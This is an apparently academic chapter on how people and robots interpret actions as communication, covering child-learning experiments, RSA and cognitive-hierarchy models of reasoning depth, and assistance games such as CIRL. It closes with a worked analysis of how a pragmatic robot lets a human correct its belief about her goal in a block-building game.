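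Four-year-olds spent an average of 47 seconds exploring the blocks after the demonstration and 25 seconds after the apparent accident. Among three-year-olds, 8 of 16 explored the blocks after the demonstration, and none of the 16 did after the accident. "Oops!" may have put children off, and more paperclips may have stuck to the block in the demonstration, so in a second experiment the experimenter said "Wow!" both times and picked up about the same number of paperclips. The four-year-olds still explored longer after the demonstration (41 seconds) than after the accident (21 seconds).

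Butler and Markman acknowledge that the children might have been responding to a deliberate action rather than to teaching, because the experimenter who acted deliberately also addressed the child. They later added a version in which the experimenter deliberately placed the block on the paperclips without addressing the child. Four-year-olds explored no more after this than after an accident, and explored more only when the experimenter addressed them. Three-year-olds didn't show the same pattern. *Preschoolers' use of communicative cues to guide inductive inference* describes six experiments with 312 children that also compare accidental, intentional and communicative versions of the same event, and reports that the version strongly affected what the children inferred.

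Ho and colleagues reanalysed the three-version experiment. Suppose a child initially thinks there is a 1/4 chance that blickets are magnetic, and paperclips are three times as likely to stick to the block if blickets are magnetic. Seeing them stick raises the probability to 1/2. Someone who only wants to tidy up has no reason to put the block on the paperclips, whether or not it is magnetic. A literal observer treats the action as a mistake, and the probability stays at 1/2 whether the experimenter's hand slipped or the experimenter chose badly.

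Someone who wants to teach has more reason to put the block on the paperclips if blickets are magnetic, because the child doesn't expect them to be. If a teacher is three times as likely to do it in that case, the probability that blickets are magnetic rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The pragmatic observer learns from both the paperclips and the experimenter's decision to show them.

The same reasoning can make children less likely to copy an action. In a study by Király, Csibra and Gergely that Ho and colleagues also modelled, infants watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her head while her hands were either free or holding a blanket around herself. The infants copied the head touch more often if her hands had been free, but the researchers detected this difference only when she had addressed the infants first. A pragmatic observer reasons that an adult who could have used her hands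 must be showing that the head matters. If her hands were busy, she is probably just showing that the light is worth switching on, which the infant can do by hand.

Addressing an infant helps only if the action shows something. In another study, by Hernik and Csibra, infants watched someone place an upside-down flower pot over an unpeeled banana, which came out peeled. The infants then looked longer at videos in which the pot produced the wrong result. This effect lasted over repeated tests if the person had addressed them, but faded after the first tests if nobody had. When the pot had left the banana unchanged, the researchers found no reliable difference in looking time, even though the person had addressed the infants.

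Ho and colleagues built these models after the results were known, and chose the starting beliefs and possible goals for each one. The blicket pattern holds over a range of settings, which makes it less likely that they picked convenient numbers. But the experimenters measured play, not the beliefs that the model calculates. Saying "Look, watch this" may also have made children pay closer attention, an effect the model leaves out.

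### When a literal reading gives no answer

In the tile games, a literal viewer could often work out the answer. Bohn and Frank showed cartoon animals to 231 adults in six experiments. When an animal turned to a pair of toys instead of a single toy that matched one of the pair, a literal viewer could only guess which toy in the pair it wanted.

In the RSA model, an animal that wants the different toy has to turn to the table with two. If it wants the other kind, turning to the single toy tells the listener this with certainty, while turning to the pair leaves the listener with a probability of 1/2. With α at 1, an animal that wants the other kind therefore turns to the pair 1/3 of the time. When an animal turns to the pair, the probability that it wants the different toy is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%, which is close to the figure of about 80% in the first experiment.

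Each participant in that experiment saw animals look, point and speak, so people might have applied a strategy from the spoken requests to the looks and points. Bohn and Frank repeated the experiment with 44 people who each saw only one of the three actions, and the figures were between 78% and 80%.

If the animal doesn't know about the single toy, it has to turn to the pair whichever toy it wants, and the prediction drops to 50%. This fits the 51% that Bohn and Frank found with the barrier. The figure was 45% when the single toy appeared only after the animal had turned.

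Bohn and Frank needed three attempts to get a clear result about intention. In each attempt, 30 people saw the animal turn by itself in some trials and because of an outside event in others.

| Outside event | Chose the different toy after an ordinary turn | Chose it after the outside event |
|---|---|---|
| Another animal says "hi" | 75% | 64% |
| A bell rings | 74% | 59% |
| A tornado spins the animal round | 80% | 53% |

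Only the tornado produced a reliable difference. An animal that turns towards a bell or a greeting still turns on purpose, so some participants may have treated the turn as a hint. A moderate difference is also easy to miss with only 30 people.

These results are good evidence that people interpret signals pragmatically when a literal reading doesn't favor one option over another. Bohn and Frank didn't fit a model to the answers, though, and they tested only one kind of inference. Since the animals were cartoons, the experiments also contain no data on how people produce such signals.

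### Designers and users

Ying and colleagues used a key-placing game to study both people who show and people who watch. Sixty designers placed keys in layouts drawn from 30 scenarios, and 50 users then rated how likely each key was to open each door.

The pragmatic model did much better than the literal model, which considers only distance, for designers (a correlation of 0.95 against 0.32), but only slightly better for users (0.95 against 0.91). The 95% confidence intervals for users overlap (0.92 to 0.97 and 0.86 to 0.94). Ying and colleagues chose each model's settings to fit the same data they tested it on, which makes all the models look better than they would on new layouts, but this can hardly explain the large gap for designers.

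In one layout, designers had to choose between the most convenient tray, which was equally far from both doors, and one that was slightly less convenient but more informative. The literal model favoured the convenient tray. The designers were much less decided, as the pragmatic model predicted.

In one layout where distance did not help users choose between the two doors, the literal model gave each door a probability of 0.5, while users gave the first door a rating of nearly 0.9. The pragmatic model also favoured the first door, but less strongly than users did. Its advantage over the literal model might have been larger if users had seen a wider range of designs. Ying and colleagues showed them only the most common placement in each scenario, which left out unusual or confusing designs.

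### Why showing makes more difference than knowing

In both of Ho and colleagues' tile games and in the key game, assuming that people want to be understood helps a lot to explain how they produce signals, but much less to explain how others read them. One reason is that a pedagogic actor chooses actions that a literal observer will understand, so observers gain less by also assuming that the actor wants to be understood.

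In the park example, the rise in correct guesses from 75% to 87.5% comes entirely from the pedagogic actor. With either actor, a pragmatic observer is correct as often as a literal one, because both guess that the grass is off limits when they see someone on the pavement. The pragmatic observer is just more confident in that guess, at 80% instead of 67%. Similarly, the instruction to viewers of the coloured tiles raised their confidence more noticeably than their accuracy.

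Ho and colleagues also gave the coloured-tile recordings to a standard learning algorithm, which treats each path as someone doing the task rather than teaching it. The algorithm estimated the colours' values more accurately from the showing group's paths than from the doing group's. In the game with green tiles, the literal model observer's belief in the right answer was 0.08 higher with the showing group's paths, and the pragmatic observer's was 0.11 higher. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the observer interpreting the paths as teaching.

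The instruction may also have had a small effect because viewers who read nothing about the player's intentions recognised the teaching for themselves. Going back and forth over orange tiles is strange behaviour for someone who only wants to reach the yellow one. Ho and colleagues tested a model observer that estimated the probability that a player was communicating. Its estimate was 0.09 higher for the showing group in the game with coloured tiles, and 0.17 higher in the game with green tiles. If human viewers noticed the difference too, the instruction added little to what they knew, and its small effect understates how much they were interpreting the actions pragmatically.

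The size of the gap also depends on which situations researchers choose. With the cartoon animals, people reached about 80%, whereas a literal reading would have left them at 50%. Pragmatic interpretation will look important in an experiment with many such ties, and almost unnecessary in one where the literal reading is usually right.

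## How deeply people reason about each other

In Bohn and Frank's cartoon experiments, participants chose the toy that a pragmatic listener should favour about 80% of the time. The RSA model comes close to this figure if all participants reason in the same way and choose with some randomness. But the average would also be 80% if six in ten participants always worked out the answer and the rest guessed, in which case nobody would behave as the model describes. Most of the results so far are averages, so we can't use them to tell these possibilities apart.

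### Levels as differences between people

Economists also have to work out how deeply people reason about each other in games of strategy. In one such game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player picks at random. A level-1 player assumes the others pick at random, expects an average of 50, and so picks 33.

The cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, assumes that people stop at different levels and that each of them thinks everyone else stopped earlier. The share of players at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution:

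$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}$$

Here τ is the average level. If it is 1.5, a value that Camerer and colleagues found to fit many games, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. A level-2 player considers only the first two groups, which are in the ratio 40 to 60. This player therefore expects an average of 40 and picks 27. To estimate τ, researchers find the value that makes the players' actual choices most probable.

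An observer can also allow for people reasoning at different levels. In the park, someone who thinks that 40% of people are literal actors and 60% are pedagogic would, on seeing a walker stay on the pavement, give the grass a 0.26 chance of being open. That is between the 1/3 they would give if they thought everyone was literal and the 1/5 if they thought everyone was pedagogic.

### Fitting one person at a time

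*Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) estimated each participant's level of reasoning. Listeners saw three creatures and a picture message, and had to pick the creature the sender meant. There were messages for the green monster, the purple monster, the red hat and the blue hat, but none for the robot or the scarf.

A listener sees a robot and a green monster, both wearing red hats, and receives the message "red hat". A level-0 listener takes the message at face value and guesses between the two. A level-1 listener imagines a sender who picks a true message at random. This sender would always send "red hat" for the robot but only half the time for the monster, so the listener assigns a probability of 2/3 to the robot being meant. A level-2 listener, which is the pragmatic listener of the RSA model, imagines a sender who prefers informative messages. With α at 1, this raises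 the robot's probability to 3/4.

In a complex display, a purple monster and a green monster both wear red hats, and the third creature is another purple monster. Each monster in a red hat has two true messages, so a level-1 listener who hears "red hat" can only guess between the two monsters. The level-2 listener takes into account that "green monster" would have identified the green one for certain, and assigns the purple monster in the red hat a probability of 0.6. The arithmetic is the same as for the blue square.

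These levels don't correspond exactly to the terms used for actions. A literal observer of actions already considers how likely someone who isn't signalling would be to act this way, as a level-1 listener does with messages.

The 51 listeners in the analysis chose the right creature in 77% of simple displays and 57% of complex ones. A model that put every listener at level 2 and every sender in a companion experiment at level 1 fitted the average choices with a correlation of 0.997, but individual listeners differed a great deal.

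Estimating someone's level is another use of Bayes' rule. Suppose a listener gets 11 of 12 simple displays and 7 of 12 complex ones right. Assume people choose correctly 90% of the time when their level gives them the answer and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If the three levels are equally common, the probability that this listener is at level 1 is 0.97. Franke and Degen jointly estimated each person's level and the share of the population at each level, so each estimate informed the others.

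The data strongly favoured a model with listeners at a mix of levels over one with 95% of them at level 2. An estimated 84% of senders were at level 1. For senders, the data slightly favoured a model with 95% at level 1 over an unrestricted mixture, but clearly favoured the mixture over a model with 99% at level 1.

In *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, Mayn and Demberg (2026) repeated the listening task with 254 people, using coloured shapes instead of creatures. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (Duff, Mayn and Demberg, 2026) reports that these listeners again fell into three groups, but in different proportions.

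| Listener | Predicted correct, simple | Predicted correct, complex | Share in Franke and Degen | Share in Mayn and Demberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 34% |
| Level 1 | 67% | 50% | 56% | 26% |
| Level 2 | 75% | 60% | 14% | 40% |

The predictions assume that α is 1 and that listeners choose in proportion to their beliefs. The two studies also grouped people by different methods, so the shares aren't exactly comparable. Still, neither found a majority at the level the RSA model assumes.

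### A simpler model of the listener

The RSA model's close fit in Frank and Goodman's original experiment may have had little to do with reasoning about the speaker. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, point out that only about 17% of the trials had an answer that required such reasoning. In a third of the trials the word fitted only one object, and in about 40% no reasoning could have determined which object was meant.

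Sikos and colleagues compared the RSA model with a literal listener who rules out objects that don't fit the word and chooses among the rest by how much they stand out. Frank and Goodman had found no significant correlation between how much objects stand out and listeners' bets, which made standing out look unimportant. But Frank and Goodman's comparison ignored which objects the word rules out, and a literal listener takes this into account too.

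In the first of three experiments, 3,374 people each did one trial as a speaker, a listener or a judge of which object stood out. The literal model's predictions correlated with listeners' choices at 0.89, and the RSA model's at 0.87. When trials where the models predict 0 or 100% were excluded, the correlations fell to 0.61 and 0.52. The literal model was significantly better in both comparisons.

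The RSA model can fit well for the wrong reason, as in scenes where the listener sees two blue boots and a blue mitt and hears "blue". Reasoning about the speaker favours the boots, because someone who meant the mitt would probably have said "mitt". But the mitt stands out, and 69% of the judges picked it without having understood any word. The RSA model combines the mitt's prominence with reasoning about the speaker and gives the mitt a probability of 58%, while the literal model gives it 69%. Among listeners, 79% chose the mitt. The RSA model favours it too, but only because its prominence outweighs the reasoning about the speaker.

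The most direct test used a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. Speakers usually chose the word that identified the object, using the shape word for the mitt 94% of the time and the colour word for the green boot 90% of the time. A listener who knew these habits and considered the objects equally likely beforehand would give the blue boot a probability of 0.84 after "blue" and 0.87 after "boot". Actual listeners made little use of the speakers' habits, choosing the blue boot 49% and 46% of the time.

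Listeners did better in the later experiments, but only with colour words. In the second, 64% chose the blue boot after "blue" and 45% after "boot". In the third, participants were told that they were helping to defuse a bomb. They found this more engaging but did no better, with 61% choosing the blue boot after "blue" and 37% after "boot". Neither model explains why the kind of word matters.

These results apply to people new to an artificial task, and don't show that listeners ignore speakers' choices in conversation. Bohn and Frank's participants readily drew the inference from looks and gestures, but the alternative in those scenes was a table with one toy on it, so the inference resembled the one in the simple displays.

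### Right answers by other routes

Someone who picks the right object may not have reasoned about the speaker. Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning*, repeated Franke and Degen's listening task and asked participants to explain two of their choices. For 27.5% of the correct answers in the simple display, participants gave some other explanation, most often that the creature looked like the message. For example, the robot's hat faced the same way as the hat in the message, while the monster's faced the other way.

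In a follow-up, Mayn and Demberg added messages for the robot and the scarf, so participants could no longer work out the answer to the simple displays by reasoning about the sender. Those who relied on shortcuts still picked the "right" creature 89% of the time. When Mayn and Demberg replaced the creatures with coloured shapes, explanations based on these shortcuts almost disappeared. People's accounts of their own thinking can be inaccurate, but here the effects of changing the pictures support them.

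Level 1, the middle level, is also doubtful. In an earlier study that Mayn and Demberg describe in their 2026 paper, the sender was a simple computer program, and participants knew how it picked among true messages. A level-1 listener imagines this kind of sender, so such a listener should have solved the simple displays, but participants took the messages literally. People who solve simple displays but not complex ones may therefore not be reasoning as level 1 describes.

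Duff and colleagues propose that people first try the strategy that takes the least effort and move on only when it fails. Their simulated listener begins by looking for objects that match the message. If more than one does, it can try a strategy like level 1 or level 2, and it guesses if it reaches its limit for trying. If a strategy fails, the listener is less likely to use it in later rounds. Simulated listeners differ in how strongly failure has this effect and in how long they keep trying before they guess.

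In a preregistered experiment, 149 people played 36 rounds and learned after each one whether they were right. Their accuracy on simple displays rose from 63% in the first quarter of the game to 74% in the last. People who spent more time on unsolvable anagrams relative to easy ones did better in the game. The effect of sensitivity to failure was uncertain.

The simulation predicted held-out answers better than a mixture of fixed RSA levels did, both here and in Mayn and Demberg's data. But it overestimated accuracy on simple displays. It also predicted slightly faster correct answers on complex displays than on simple ones, whereas people took longer on the complex ones (a median of 3.7 seconds against 3.1).

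Mayn and Demberg (2026) found that people who scored better on logical reasoning and theory of mind were more likely to draw the inferences, but found no evidence that working memory mattered. A fitted level therefore seems to reflect a person's reasoning ability and effort on the task, as well as how they think about other minds.

### Choosing the number of levels

There is little reason to model very deep reasoning in these games. Franke and Degen classified only one of 50 senders as most likely to be at level 2, one level above the RSA speaker. Further levels also added little accuracy in the park.

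The right depth of reasoning may differ between the person who signals and the person who watches. Senders are mostly informative, so an observer has good reason to consider that an actor may be trying to teach them something. An actor has less reason to rely on the observer to work out why they chose a particular signal. If 40% of listeners always solve complex displays and the rest guess correctly half the time, a message that requires this reasoning succeeds 70% of the time. If only 14% always solve them, it succeeds 57% of the time. A signal that also works when taken literally is much safer.

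A modeller can estimate what share of people reason at each level instead of assuming one level for everybody. But shares estimated from one task may not hold for another, and practice can change them. The estimate also depends on which strategies the modeller includes. A model with only three levels has to classify someone who matches hats by their direction as one of the three, just as an observer who forgets the park has to conclude that the woman is going to the café or the library.

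### Communicating by moving tokens

The Tacit Communication Game shows how people invent signals when they have no words. Buidze and colleagues used a version of it to study surprising movements. In the game, only the sender knows which position on the grid each player has to reach, and she has to show her partner the right position by how she moves her own token. *Recipient design in human communication* (2012) compares the game to signalling to somebody behind a window.

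Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij simulated players with different levels of theory of mind. A level-0 sender learns by trial and error which movements bring her partner to the right place. A level-1 sender asks where she would go if she saw the same path. If her partner's position lies on her direct route, she can see that passing through it would look like ordinary travel, so she has a reason to stop or turn back there. A level-2 sender also considers that her partner may be wondering why she chose that path.

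In the simulations, theory of mind helped pairs set up communication more quickly, though the benefit depended on which player had it. This explains why the ability would be useful, but people might manage with something simpler. For example, a sender could make an unexpected move at her partner's position without working out what he will think.

*Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication* (2025) explores whether senders can communicate through surprise instead of complex reasoning about the receiver's mind. Forty people played as receivers with four simulated senders, for 30 rounds each. Three senders used reasoning levels 0, 1 and 2, and the fourth used surprise. The researchers measured receivers' accuracy and speed, and compared the simulated messages with those of human senders. If receivers understand the surprising sender well,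 successful communication in this game is weak evidence that people use higher levels of reasoning.

Better evidence would come from situations where following a simple rule and taking a partner's perspective lead to different signals. *Recipient design in human communication* looks for situations in which people adapt their signals to a partner in ways that simple rules can't explain.

### Whether the problem is too hard to solve

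Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in 2011 that inferring and producing signals of this kind can be intractable, meaning that the computation required becomes unmanageable as the problem gets larger. They analysed the sender's and receiver's tasks separately and concluded that the difficulty depends on features of the situation.

A sender who can make eight moves, each in one of four directions, has 65,536 possible messages, and with sixteen moves she has more than four billion. This alone doesn't make the problem intractable. A route planner can find the shortest path without listing every route, because the best way onward from a place doesn't depend on how the traveller got there. When someone is signalling, the best next move depends on the earlier ones, because the observer draws conclusions from the whole path. The observer's task also grows if people can have several goals at once,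 since ten possible stops can form 1,024 combinations.

Shafto and colleagues, Ho and colleagues, and Franke and Degen all present their models as descriptions of the problem people solve, rather than of the steps they take to solve it. This protects the models from some objections, such as that a listener might reach the answer through habit and never think about what a speaker would have said.

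Suggesting that people solve the problem by steps nobody has discovered yet doesn't answer the objection about intractability. If the problem is intractable, no procedure can solve it in a reasonable time, including an undiscovered one. Defenders of the model can reply that people face only easy versions of the problem, with few goals and short paths, or that they settle for approximate answers. Both replies are plausible, but the first limits what the model covers, and the second can't be tested until someone specifies the approximation. Most of the experiments used small grids and a handful of goals, so they provide little evidence about larger problems.

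The reply also can't justify a model that fits only averages. Franke and Degen imagine a group in which half the people seek risk and half avoid it to the same degree. The group is neutral about risk on average, but explaining why neutrality is rational would explain nobody's behaviour. The reply doesn't help against Sikos and colleagues' literal listener either, because this listener ignores the speaker's choice of words altogether rather than solving the same problem by a shortcut.

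Duff and colleagues offer a different defence, that people can do the reasoning but often don't think it is worth the effort. They acknowledge that such a defence could excuse almost any failure, so they predict who should do well from a separate measure of persistence. The experiment supported this prediction, but their model still doesn't show that the people who did badly could have done the reasoning.

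### Brain activity during indirect requests

*Theory of Mind and the brain substrates of direct and indirect communicative action understanding* (Tomasello, Boux and Pulvermüller, 2025) reviews brain studies of indirect remarks, such as "It's cold here" as a request to close the window. Brain scans consistently show more activity for indirect remarks than for direct ones in the medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and the temporo-parietal junction on both sides of the brain. These regions are also active when people reason about others' beliefs.

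Many of the studies changed two things at once. In one, a job applicant says "I have read a lot of books in German during college". This directly answers a question about how the applicant learned German, but it is an indirect excuse if the interviewer asked about certified courses. The extra brain activity could come from the indirectness or from the excuse. Direct requests and promises also activate some of the same regions more than plain replies do, so the activity isn't unique to hidden meanings.

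Studies that separate indirectness from requests for action have produced conflicting results about the temporo-parietal junction. One study found more activity there and in the medial prefrontal cortex for indirect replies than for direct ones. It also found that activity in regions involved in movement differed between indirect requests and indirect replies. This suggests that the first two regions respond to indirectness and the movement regions respond to the request for action.

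Another study used magnetic pulses to temporarily disrupt the right temporo-parietal junction. People normally take longer to understand indirect remarks than direct ones. After the stimulation, participants no longer took longer to understand indirect acceptances and refusals of offers than direct statements. They still took longer to understand indirect statements, which differed from the direct statements only in being indirect. The region may therefore be active during indirect remarks without being necessary for understanding indirectness itself.

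The review also covers experiments in which people conveyed a location on a grid by moving a shape. The results suggest that another region, the right posterior superior temporal sulcus, is active and causally relevant. We can't tell from any of these studies how many levels of reasoning people use, because the studies didn't vary the depth of reasoning and these regions may also support attention and other abilities. Scanning people during the simple and complex displays would test this more directly, because the task stays the same while the required depth of reasoning changes.

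## A robot that helps while it infers the goal

Suppose a robot is travelling ahead of the woman on the path. Before she reaches the junction, it has to choose between joining the queue at the café and collecting her books from the library desk. Going to the right place saves her the equivalent of 3 steps. A literal robot that starts at 50/50 gives the café a probability of 0.58 if she drifts left and 0.45 if she keeps to the middle, so it goes to the café if she drifts and to the library if she doesn't. If she wants the café, drifting left adds half a step to her walk but saves her 3.

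In belief-directed planning, the modeller had to decide how much the woman cares about being understood, and set κ accordingly. Here the robot will act on what it concludes about her goal, so she gets a better result if it concludes correctly, even if she places no value on the robot's beliefs in themselves.

### A reward that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described this kind of situation as a game in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. The word "cooperative" in the original name distinguishes it from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot passively watches a person and infers a reward function by assuming that the person is simply doing the task well.

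An assistance game has the same ingredients as the Markov decision process for the woman's walk, but with two people's worth of actions. In state *s*, the human takes an action *a_H* and the robot takes an action *a_R*. Both then receive the reward *r(s, a_H, a_R; g)*, which depends on the human's goal *g*. Both players know how probable each goal was at the start. They try to maximise the total reward they can expect, with later rewards discounted by γ:

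$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_{H,t}, a_{R,t}; g)\right]$$

The robot tries to increase the human's reward but doesn't adopt that reward as its own. If it learns from someone's morning behaviour that they want coffee, it should help them get coffee rather than try to get coffee for itself.

An example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows that nobody has to add a separate reward for teaching. While a robot watches, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then works alone and can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

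Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02 and a mixed pair is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. A literal robot would then conclude that θ is below 0.5, take the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes a mixed pair instead, the robot concludes that the two items are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the pair they make themselves but gains 4.1 on what the robot makes.

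Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while a mixed pair followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever θ is, so the mixed pair is best for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would choose it only if θ were exactly 0.5. This proves that an expert's ordinary behaviour isn't always the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects that behaviour.

### Planning as a team

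Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed that the best pair of strategies depends on the past only through the present state and the robot's belief about the goal. Their method for finding this pair assumes that both players are perfectly rational and can agree on their strategies in advance. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaces the perfectly rational human with one who follows the softmax rule.

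Let *Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; g)* be the total reward the team can expect if the goal is *g*, the robot's belief is *b*, and the two players take these actions now. The human sees the robot's action first and then chooses her own:

$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s,b,a_R;g) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,b,a_H,a_R;g)}$$

The robot knows that she chooses in this way, so it uses the same probabilities as likelihoods in Bayes' rule:

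$$b'(g) \propto \pi_H(a_H \mid s,b,a_R;g)\,b(g)$$

The robot doesn't know the goal, so it picks the action with the highest value on average, given its belief and the human's likely response:

$$\pi_R(s,b) = \arg\max_{a_R} \sum_{g} b(g) \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s,b,a_R;g)\,Q(s,b,a_H,a_R;g)$$

The last equation, known as a Bellman equation, defines the value of acting now as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

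$$Q(s,b,a_H,a_R;g) = r(s,a_H,a_R;g) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',b',a_H',\pi_R(s',b');g)\big]$$

These equations are circular. The value of the human's action depends on the robot's belief afterwards, *b'*. That belief depends on how likely she was to take the action, which depends on the action's value. Fisac and colleagues start at the end of the task, where no later decision depends on the robot's belief, and work backwards. At each step they look for a fixed point, as in the model of teachers and learners.

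Fisac and colleagues call the result a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. There can be more than one such equilibrium, as with the two conventions for raising a hand. The model assumes that she can work out what the robot believes, and treats her errors about this as part of the randomness in her choices.

### The simulated kitchen

Fisac and colleagues tried this in a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread, while salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The human and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. The team gets a reward only if it makes the dish the human wants, and she can't tell the robot which one that is.

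In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. A literal robot learns too little from this and makes the wrong dish. From the same actions, a pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad and knew the robot was unsure would have added spinach.

With four recipes and a robot that starts with no preference among them, the teams succeeded this often:

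| Simulated human | Literal human and literal robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so a human with β = 1 spoils many dishes whatever the robot believes. She also signals nearly as unreliably as she cooks. With β = 5, she is about 148 times as likely to take an action that guarantees success as one that guarantees failure. The literal pair still fails more than half the time at β = 5, and it fails 29% of the time even when the human never makes a mistake.

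The human was simulated and followed the softmax rule exactly, and the robot knew her β. The comparison also changes both partners at once, so the 97% doesn't show how well a pragmatic robot would do with somebody who isn't signalling.

These calculations take a lot of computing power. The most direct method considers every rule the human could follow, where a rule assigns an action to each possible goal. With 4 actions and 10 goals there are 4¹⁰ such rules, or more than a million, and the planner has to combine each one with every action of the robot. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using the fact that the human already knows her goal. Given a candidate plan for how the robot will respond, the planner can work out directly what she would do for each goal and ignore all her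 other rules.

In a similar cooking game with two ingredients, the new method cut the time to solve three recipes from 395 seconds to 0.11. The direct method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved six in 0.31 seconds. Waiting again served as a signal. In one solution, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich, although doing nothing would be a poor choice if she were cooking alone.

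Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study with real people, which they describe as very preliminary. They found some encouraging signs that people teach a robot through their actions and that a robot trained on the game can use this teaching.

### When the person can't correct the robot

If the robot on the path had started by giving the café a probability of only 0.2, the woman's drift to the left would have raised it to 0.25. The robot would have gone to the library whatever she did. A literal robot can therefore remain wrong about a person's goal even if the person never makes a mistake.

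In July 2026, Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, worked out exactly how far a literal robot's belief can go. Suppose that goal A has *k* equally good actions for someone working alone, and that goal B has *m*, including all of A's. A perfectly reliable literal actor picks each of A's actions with probability 1/*k* if the goal is A, and 1/*m* if it is B. If the robot initially gives A a probability of *b*, its belief in A after seeing one of these actions is

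$$\frac{b/k}{b/k + (1-b)/m} = \frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}$$

This is below 1 unless the robot was certain to begin with. Lazarski and Fisac call it an inference ceiling because a literal robot can't exceed it by assuming that the human is more reliable.

They illustrate the ceiling with a human and a robot who take turns to build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. Goal A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and goal B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1, so the payoffs are:

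| Human's block | Robot's block | Points if the goal is A | Points if the goal is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Up | 0 | 2 |
| Up | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Up | Up | −2 | 0 |

A person working alone towards A has to place the next block at the side. Someone working towards B can place the two blocks in either order, so "side" and "up" are equally good. With *k* = 1 and *m* = 2, the ceiling is 2*b*/(1 + *b*). If *b* = 0.2, the robot's belief in A after "side" is 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33.

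The robot still assigns B a higher probability than A, so it places its block on top and completes B. If the human places her block on top instead, the robot's probability for B rises to 1, and it completes B with a block at the side. She wants A but cannot get it, whatever she does. The same happens whenever *b* is below 1/3, because the ceiling is then below 1/2. In AI safety, a system is corrigible if people can correct it, and Lazarski and Fisac describe the literal robot as incorrigible in the short term.

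### Breaking the ceiling in four steps

The human could correct the robot if it understood why she had chosen "side" over "up". Lazarski and Fisac give the robot this understanding through a short hierarchy of imagined players. They apply the sequence of literal actor, literal observer, pedagogic actor and pragmatic observer to an assistance game. Here *b* is again 0.2, the robot's β is 1 and the human's is 5. As in the paper, the literal human never makes a mistake, so the β of 5 applies only to the pedagogic human.

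**The literal human** always chooses "side" if the goal is A, and chooses "side" half the time if it is B.

**The literal robot** gives A a probability of 1/3 after "side". Placing its own block at the side is then worth 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 points on average, and placing it on top is worth 2 × 2/3 = 1.33. With β at 1, the robot copies the human's "side" with probability

$$x = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.33-0.67}} = 0.34$$

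After "up", it is certain that the goal is B, so a block at the side is worth 2 and another on top is worth 0. It makes the mistake of copying "up" with probability

$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{2}} = 0.12$$

**The pedagogic human** considers how this literal robot would respond. If her goal is A, "side" earns 2 points when the robot copies her and nothing otherwise, while "up" loses 2 points when the robot copies her. If her goal is B, both actions earn 2 points when the robot does the opposite.

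| Her goal | Value of "side" | Value of "up" | Probability of "side" with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2*x* = 0.68 | −2*y* = −0.24 | 0.99 |
| B | 2(1 − *x*) = 1.32 | 2(1 − *y*) = 1.76 | 0.10 |

"Side" and "up" were equally good for B when she worked alone. Now "up" is better, because it leaves the robot in no doubt about what to do next.

**The pragmatic robot** uses the probabilities in the last column as its likelihoods. When it sees "side", its belief in A is

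$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.2}{0.99 \times 0.2 + 0.10 \times 0.8} = 0.71$$

A block at the side is now worth 1.43 points and a block on top 0.57, so this robot places its block at the side and completes A instead of choosing at random. Its belief that the human wants A approaches 1 as the human's β increases. The robot assumes that people who want B will choose "up", so if someone who wants B puts a block at the side without thinking about the robot, the robot will build the wrong shape.

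### When one round of reasoning is enough

The hierarchy could continue with a human who plans around the pragmatic robot, and so on. Lazarski and Fisac prove that it can stop after the pragmatic robot if the game meets two conditions, which they apply in the limit where both players are perfectly reliable.

The pedagogic human's best actions for each goal must differ from her best actions for every other goal. The robot can then identify the goal from a single action. In the block game, "side" means A and "up" means B.

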